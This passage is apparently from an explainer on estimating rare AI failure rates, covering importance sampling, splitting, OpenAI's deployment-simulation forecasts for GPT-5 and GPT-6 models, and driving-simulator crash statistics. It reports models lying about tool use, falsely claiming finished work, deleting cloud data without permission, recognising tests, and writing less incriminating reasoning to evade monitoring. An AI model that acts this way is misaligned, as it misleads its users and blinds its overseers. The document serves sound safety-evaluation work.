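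This is model error in the generator, and ordinary checks of realism may not reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of inputs can be almost identical by two standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. For a deployment of size n, their proof moves only two inputs in every n to a much higher risk, which is too few to affect any average but enough to determine the worst case.

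More real data can help, but the operator would need about 30,000 real prompts for a 95% chance of including even one example of the jailbreak. The operator would need well over 100,000 before the ten highest scores were all likely to come from jailbreak prompts. The line would then describe the tail of the jailbreak scores rather than a mixture of two kinds of prompt.

An operator who already suspects a particular kind of input can write examples by hand and score them. The scores show how dangerous such inputs are, but the operator still needs real traffic, or a defensible guess, to estimate how common they are. With that estimate, the operator can use importance sampling to combine the examples with ordinary traffic in the right proportions.

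## Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

Ordinary simulation produces mostly uneventful years. For the service with 2.5 incidents a year, estimating the chance of a year with ten or more to within 10% takes about 360,000 simulated years. Importance sampling can reach the same precision with about 400. The operator changes the generator to make bad years common, then corrects for this by counting each one as a small fraction of a bad year.

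### How the weights work

Let p(x) be the probability of a simulated year, prompt or reply x under the original generator, and q(x) its probability under the altered one. Let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The operator draws from the altered generator, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), and divides the total weight by the number of draws. On average, the result is

Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x).

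The q(x) terms cancel, leaving the failure rate of the original generator. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it averages to that rate over many runs.

This works only if q(x) is above zero for every failure that the original generator can produce. If the altered generator never produces some kind of failure, the sum on the left omits it, and weighting can't correct for that.

Suppose the operator draws incidents at a rate of 10 a year instead of 2.5. Dividing one Poisson formula by the other gives a year with k incidents the weight

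e^7.5 × 0.25^k.

The weight is about 0.0017 for a year with ten incidents and 0.0001 for a year with twelve. In a run of 1,000 years, about 542 have ten or more incidents. Adding up their weights and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.028%, the correct answer, with a standard error of 6% of that value.

### When a few weights decide the answer

A rate of 10 works well, but raising it to 30 would make the estimate useless, even though practically every simulated year would then be a bad one.

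| Incidents a year in the generator | Bad years in a run of 1,000 | Effective number of bad years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (unaltered) | 0.3 | 0.3 | Zero in 76% of runs |
| 10 | 542 | 195 | Within about 6% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1 or 2 | Usually far too low |

At the true rate of 2.5, most bad years have exactly ten incidents. When sampling at a rate of 30, a year with exactly ten comes up about once in 66,000 draws and has a weight of 14. A run of 1,000 years will probably contain none, and its estimate will usually be hundreds or thousands of times too low. If one does come up, that year alone raises the estimate to about 1.4%, which is 50 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but that doesn't help an operator who has only one run.

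The third column of the table is the usual warning sign. To calculate it, the operator adds up the failures' weights, squares the total, and divides by the sum of the squared weights. The result equals the actual number of failures when the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. Repeating the run with new seeds or a slightly different alteration can also expose the problem.

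These checks can miss a kind of failure that hasn't appeared in the sample. Suppose the earlier jailbreak makes up one prompt in 10,000 and works 90% of the time, while ordinary prompts fail 50 times in a million. The true rate is then 140 failures per million. If an operator tests 500 jailbreaks and 500 ordinary prompts, about 450 jailbreaks succeed. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so together they contribute 90 per million to the estimate. Because their weights are equal, the effective number of failures is 450, which makes the estimate look reliable. But there is a 97.5% chance that none of the 500 ordinary prompts fails, and the estimate then leaves out more than a third of the true rate. If one does fail, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2,090 per million.

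### Many replies to one request

Some failures are rare replies to a fixed prompt, as when a model refuses a request thousands of times and then complies. Others come from rare prompts, such as an odd one that the model mishandles every time. To sample these failures more often, the researcher changes the distribution of replies in the first case and the distribution of prompts in the second.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* studies rare outputs by comparing how often models fail on 313 harmful requests when they answer each one once and when they answer it 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed on 1.6% of the requests after one try, but after 10,000 tries they had failed at least once on 74.0% and 63.9%, respectively. A single answer per request therefore hid a difference between the two models. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rates, with 0.3% after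 one try and 17.9% after 10,000.

Some of these increases may come from errors by the grader, which is another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to fail at least once on about 63% of requests when each was tried 10,000 times. Importance sampling doesn't correct these errors.

To avoid so much sampling, the researchers drew replies from a version of each model that they had made more failure-prone, and weighted each harmful reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. This ratio is a product over every word in the reply, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently for each word, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then 10,000 replies of 200 words are only about as informative as three replies from the original model. With a standard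 deviation of 0.05, they are about as informative as 6,100. The altered model therefore has to fail more often while otherwise staying close to the original. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose a version that balanced these two goals.

The method matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved more replies where failures were rarer.

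The brute-force estimates used 10,000 replies per request, and the comparison left out requests where none of those replies failed, so it barely tests estimates far below one in 10,000. Some of the method's estimates are much lower, including five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. When another model reworded that request 25 times, the riskiest version had an estimated failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000. A precise figure for one wording may therefore be a poor measure of the risk from users who phrase the same request differently.

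### Searching for rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs in small models that always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so all the randomness was in the prompt. They picked tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts, and measured the true rates with 4.3 billion prompts per model and type of prompt. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

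Two versions of importance sampling did best, beating a method that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated its tail. One version sampled prompt tokens more often if they tended to make the target more likely. The other changed a prompt one token at a time, in a random walk towards prompts that made the target more likely.

Wu and Hilton point out that a method for finding bad prompts can be adapted to estimate their rate if someone can calculate the weights. They could do this in their experiments because they built the prompts from independent random tokens with known probabilities. Nobody knows the probability that a real user will type a particular paragraph, so an operator would have to estimate it with a prompt generator, and any error in the generator would carry over into the weights.

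Importance sampling also fails if the search finds no bad prompts. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the chance of getting that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

The follow-up *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found the same problem in practice, as the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which an operator wouldn't have. The follow-up instead used splitting, an older method that approaches a rare failure in stages.

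### Splitting and bridges

Splitting needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing. For a one-in-a-million failure, it might work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random cases and score them.
2. Keep the 100 that came closest to failure, and note the lowest score among them.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, then vary each copy at random. Reject any change that takes the score below that level, and accept the others in a way that keeps the cases as realistic as the original generator's.
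4. Repeat until the level reaches actual failure, then multiply the fractions kept.

If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the cases, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the copies become fully independent at each stage, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million cases for that precision, while splitting needs 6,000 plus the runs needed to vary the copies. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses the same approach to estimate how often a network fails.

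The follow-up to Wu and Hilton's study varied the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older extrapolation method, but more scattered across tokens. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, so it scored better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. The true rates were also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. None of the models had more than four layers, and some of the activations the new method produced may not correspond to any real text.

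Bridge methods replace the hard cut-off at each stage with a gradual tilt towards failure. They compare samples from neighbouring stages to estimate how much rarer each stage is than the last, which works best when the stages overlap. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) also trained normalizing flows to reshape neighbouring stages so they overlapped more. They gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs.

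| Simulated system | Failure rate | Typical error, ordinary sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 1 in 43,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 1 in 4,200 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1 in 63,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing agent using attention | 1 in 40,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent using a world model | 1 in 105,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

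Splitting did worse than ordinary sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failures lay in a thin, irregular region that the copies could not explore well. The true rates came from 50 million ordinary runs for the rockets and the hill-climbing car, but only two million for the racing agents, which would include about 50 failures of one agent and 19 of the other. The racing agents had almost the same average score, so comparing averages would not have revealed that one failed badly more than twice as often as the other.

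*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling to handle this problem. An AI service probably has many unrelated ways to fail, so a search that explores one of them thoroughly could still miss the others.

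Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied related methods to whole replies. They kept the opening of a text, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version partly according to how extreme it was. They repeated this while varying how strongly they favored extreme texts, then combined the results. They tested the method on a harmless behavior, estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

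### Learning where the failures are

Sampling is most efficient when the researcher can predict which inputs are risky. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that the best altered distribution draws each input in proportion to

p(x) × √(chance of failure on x).

In the jailbreak example, only about 1.3% of the test prompts should then be jailbreaks, instead of half. Ordinary sampling would need only about 2.7 times as many prompts as this ideal mix, because the operator can't tell which ordinary prompts are risky.

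Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to make such predictions. Their simulated humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for the network to learn from, so they used failures from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. They measured how many attempts each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Using the predictions reduced that number from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold reduction, and from 11,000 to 750 for a simulated racing car, about 14-fold. The paper's larger figures, 3,100-fold and 198-fold, are for finding a single failure, which is much easier than estimating a rate.

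The true rates came from 20 million ordinary attempts for the humanoid and five million for the car. The reduction in attempts depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. If the predictor underestimates the chance of some kind of failure, a limited sample will often underestimate the overall failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of attempts.

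Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the amount of testing needed by much more by altering the traffic around an automated car. A neural network learned when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. At all other times the traffic behaved normally and the ratio of probabilities was 1. This kept the weight for a whole drive, which is the product of these ratios, from becoming extreme.

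On a simulated two-lane highway, the method raised the crash rate from about one in 6 million short drives to one in 300. After weighting, it needed 91,000 drives to reach a set precision, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in ordinary simulated traffic. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940 times. The estimate agreed with a reference run of 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, but at the ordinary crash rate that run would include only about 37 crashes. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the method needs far fewer drives, but it couldn't rule out a bias of 10% or 20%. One way of training the network produced many crashes but underestimated their true rate.

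Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would take more than 20 million drives in normal traffic, over 100,000 times as many. The saving can't be checked directly because 20 million drives are too many to carry out.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator of failure probability with an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples. The bound covers sampling error, but not inaccuracies in the simulator.

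### The errors that remain

All these studies took their true rates from the same simulator or model they were sampling, so they tested only whether a method matches the result of much longer sampling. They did not test how realistic driving simulators are. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between simulated and real conditions could make people overconfident in a system.

For the service with five logged incidents, importance sampling reduces the computation needed to get the 0.028% figure but doesn't make it more trustworthy, because the figure still assumes a rate of 2.5 incidents a year. The method also can't account for a kind of failure that the generator leaves out. If the generator gives a new jailbreak zero probability, every example of it has a weight of zero, no matter how many the operator tests.

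Sampling failures more often can still reduce the computation needed to explore the fitting error. The operator can reuse the years drawn at 10 incidents a year for any true rate λ by changing the weight to e^(10 − λ) × (λ/10)^k. A single run of 400 years then gives the chance of a bad year at every rate in the 95% interval, with a standard error of about 12% or less. This avoids a separate simulation for every rate in the outer loop, which helps if each year takes a lot of computation.

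### The danger of provoking failures

Estimating a rate in this way requires many real examples of the failure. For a chatbot, that means creating a version that gives harmful answers more readily and collecting those answers. If either leaked, it could do more damage than the original's rare failures. An altered agent would need a sealed environment with simulated tools. Feng and colleagues took a similar precaution by using virtual traffic, so the real car had nothing to hit when a simulated vehicle cut in.

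Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people find exploits, but they expect attackers to have little interest in it, since simpler searches find failures without estimating how often they occur. This is less reassuring when the method requires making a more dangerous model, which an attacker could use without doing the statistical correction. The models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* already had public weights, so outsiders could have altered them, but the developer of a closed model would be creating a new hazard. For the most dangerous subjects, straight-line extrapolation may be safer, because it can use the model's probability of writing a chosen sentence without having the model write it.

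## How well simulated deployments predicted chatbot misbehaviour

The studies of importance sampling compared each estimate with a longer run of the same simulator. Deployment simulation has faced a harder test, because OpenAI later released the models it had simulated and could count how often they actually misbehaved. Williams and colleagues used those counts to score forecasts for three releases. The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. But for GPT-5.4, the only release whose outcome the researchers didn't already know, it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change.

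### Three forecasts from four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. For each forecast, the new model answered prefixes from its predecessor's conversations. The researchers then compared the resulting failure rates with those in the new model's own conversations.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Number | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
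| GPT-5 | August to November 2025 | 200,000 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | November to December 2025 | 200,000 | After the fact |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 200,000 | After the fact |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 | Before anyone saw the outcome |

Eleven of the 20 categories covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

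Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic but kept the same categories, measurement period and scoring rules. They registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The scored forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely before the release.

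The researchers compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The first, a no-change forecast, repeated the previous model's real rates. The second used difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. To convert a model's score on these prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the real rate. Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model.

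### Scoring a forecast

Most of the results use a multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of two whether the real rate is 5 or 20. The ratio is infinite if one of the rates is zero, so the researchers apply their (K + ½)/(N + 1) formula to the real counts as well as the simulated ones. The formula gives the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior for a proportion. In a sample of 200,000, it raises the rate for a single flagged reply from 0.5 to 0.75 per 100,000 but barely changes the rate for 100 flagged replies.

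For the formal comparisons, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. With a forecast rate p, and K flagged replies among N real ones, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower is better, and on average a forecaster does best by giving the true rate. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for rare events, a forecast scores worse than a perfect one by about

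q ln(q/p) − q + p,

where q is the real rate, K/N. This penalty depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on the size of the error. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5, and the forecast for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5. Fabricated facts were about 70 times as common, so the smaller error cost about 40 times as much. A few common behaviours therefore largely decide the average score, whatever happens in the rare categories.

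To compare two methods, the researchers took the difference between their scores in each category. If the methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. They tried every combination of signs, about a million for 20 categories. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did.

### Large changes and small ones

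Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with difficult prompts in nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The simulation's one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies when the simulation had predicted a fall. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

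Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Such ties are a weakness of a fixed test, but they affect the comparison a good deal. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the prompts in nine, so neither was much better than chance.

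Difficult prompts work less well for estimating a rate. GPT-5.4 didn't fail on any of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, and the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they found and corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

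Across all three releases and 20 categories, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with some errors roughly ten times larger. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that correctly identifies the common ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was about as accurate as the no-change forecast. The published rates give correlations of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and each has a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

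| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
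| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |

The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the result doesn't support the claim that the simulation was more accurate. It also doesn't show that the simulation was less accurate, because a test on 20 categories, with a few dominating the average, could easily miss a moderate advantage.

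The result was also sensitive to a single number. The researchers initially recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. With the wrong figure, the average favoured the simulation and the p-value was 0.20. Correcting this error accounts for the entire shift in the average.

Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that the simulation has a fixed bias. The no-change forecast avoids this bias because it starts from a real measurement, which gives it an advantage when little changes. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

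That split somewhat favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group. An operator also can't know before release which categories belong there. But the simulation can warn of a change, which a no-change forecast never can. It correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Judging by its results so far, the simulation is more useful for warning of large changes than for replacing last month's measured rates.

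The two methods could also be combined. The simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were almost equal, at 37.6 and 36.5. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the second simulated rate to the first gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. This works only if the simulation is biased by about the same factor for both models.

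The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that simulated deployments beat difficult prompts, but omitted that they did not beat the no-change forecast. It also reported that they predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time (12 out of 13), without mentioning that this figure covers only disallowed content.

### Why the largest forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

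GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. The predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce about three flagged replies in 200,000 and the real rate about 70, a difference too large to be sampling error.

It could have come from the simulated environment or from outdated prefixes. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. If we call the resulting rate the own-prefix rate, then

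real rate / forecast = (real rate / own-prefix rate) × (own-prefix rate / forecast).

The first ratio compares real and simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the error from the environment. The second compares two simulations with the same model and environment but different prefixes, so it measures the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations. These errors can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be correct despite both errors.

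The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

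If they are right, the worst errors should be fairly easy to reduce. A developer can also measure the environment's error before the next release by simulating the current model on its own traffic. The error from old prefixes is harder to check in advance, because the new model's conversations don't exist yet. This error was small here, but the four models were similar and people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result for a model with major new abilities.

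### How rare a new behaviour the audit could find

The forecasts covered behaviours that the researchers already knew about. They also predicted that the automated audit of real conversations would find no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4 above a certain rate. To set that rate, they assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the audit would always notice one that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 conversations. The calculation takes three steps:

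1. The chance of missing any of the ten kinds is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one. To keep the total below 5%, the chance for each must be at most 0.5%.
2. The number of appearances follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly. For the chance of fewer than ten appearances to be only 0.5%, the average must be about 20.
3. An average of 20 in 700,000 is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or one in 35,000.

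| Real rate | Average appearances in 700,000 | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 3.5 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 70,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 1 in 47,000 | 15 | 7% |
| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

This threshold is for the check after release, when the researchers had 700,000 real conversations. The simulation before release used only about 200,000 prefixes, so under the same assumptions its threshold would be 20 in 200,000, or one in 10,000. OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 is much lower because it applies to known behaviours, for which a grader already exists and a single flagged reply counts.

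Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The researchers tested it only on calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about when they ran the audit. If the audit detected only one appearance in five, the threshold would rise to about 14 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Such a failure is 286 times rarer than the audit's threshold, so detecting it under the same assumptions would take about 200 million conversations. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it, as importance sampling does, but note that this wouldn't help if the failure depends on a new ability that old prefixes don't bring out.

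### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When they used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

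An average error of 2.44 is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Estimates this accurate would be enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often not enough to tell whether a new release is better or worse than the last.

A companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and gives a better idea of how much the estimates' errors vary. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. WildChat data reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations came from models that predate the behaviour.

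For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for most of that figure, since the average error across all misalignment categories was only 3.6. The short conversations in the WildChat sample explain the weaker estimates. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

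Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to mislead. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement is encouraging for comparisons between companies, but it doesn't validate the failure rates, because they had no real usage data from the other companies. They also suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary flaws, such as invented facts, rather than rare and serious misbehaviour.

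### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. An earlier card, for GPT-5.4, estimated that 46.6 replies per 100,000 would violate the harassment policy (published as 99.9534% not violating it). Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000. Their revised forecast of 36.5 was further off, so greater realism didn't improve the forecast for every category.

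The next set of forecasts, for GPT-5.5, was never fairly scored. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation so much that the new measurements were not comparable with the old forecasts. Every improvement to the simulation or graders can make earlier forecasts impossible to check, which makes it harder to build a track record. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them alongside the new ones.

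OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with one of GPT-5.5. It forecast that the new model would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, with little change in disallowed content overall. OpenAI treated a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance and did not correct for testing many categories, so some of the reported changes could be noise.

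OpenAI also measured the error from the simulated environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Some of this is sampling error. For example, with 20 flagged replies in each sample, estimates of two equal rates would be within a factor of 1.7 of each other about 90% of the time. OpenAI found that sampling error could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it couldn't explain several of the errors for misalignment. These figures exclude the error from using old prefixes, so they don't show how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts were.

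OpenAI partly checked a forecast for coding agents used by its own staff. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found increases of similar size. However, some of the prefixes came from work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's traffic.

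OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats this exercise with 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If we treat the flags as independent and account only for sampling error, the reduction could be between about 30% and 70%.

This reduction may be smaller in real use. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. GPT-5.2 could hardly detect the simulation, but that result didn't carry over to a newer model working as an agent. The reduction was still about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

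The other reason is that the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. A model that misbehaved just as often but wrote less about it could receive fewer flags. The problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests and is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

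Companies other than OpenAI also use simulation before release, for the less demanding purpose of finding faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations. Each batch takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank doesn't try to reproduce real failure rates this way, and it bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

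## What driving simulators show about crash rates

Automated driving has the best real-world record for checking a simulated failure rate. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and police and regulators collect crash reports. The record shows that traffic simulators can reproduce the human crash rates that researchers fit them to, but there is much less public evidence that they can predict the crash rate of a new automated driver.

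### 275 million miles

In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were no worse. Their calculation amounts to the rule of three, with miles in place of conversations. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive without a death for

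3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety," a 2016 RAND report, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same level of confidence, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

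Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. To estimate the rate within 20%, researchers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to put a ceiling on the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

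Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire. At that rate, it could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it drives those miles with passengers on public roads, so the result comes too late to inform the decision to launch.

### Simulators that never crash

Many traffic simulators are useless for estimating crash rates because their designers built them to avoid crashes. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports a test of one automated driver in two simulated worlds, for about 1.2 million miles in each. The driver had no crashes in SUMO, a widely used simulator, and 276 in simulated traffic fitted to recorded human driving.

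The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.4 crashes per million miles for the SUMO run. The other simulator's rate was about 90 times that bound. The bound accounts for sampling error but not model error, such as SUMO's omission of the behaviour that causes crashes.

Simulators that learn from driving recordings often produce far higher crash rates than real driving, because small errors in predicted movements matter most when two cars are close together, and the recordings contain few such moments.

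### Learning a roundabout

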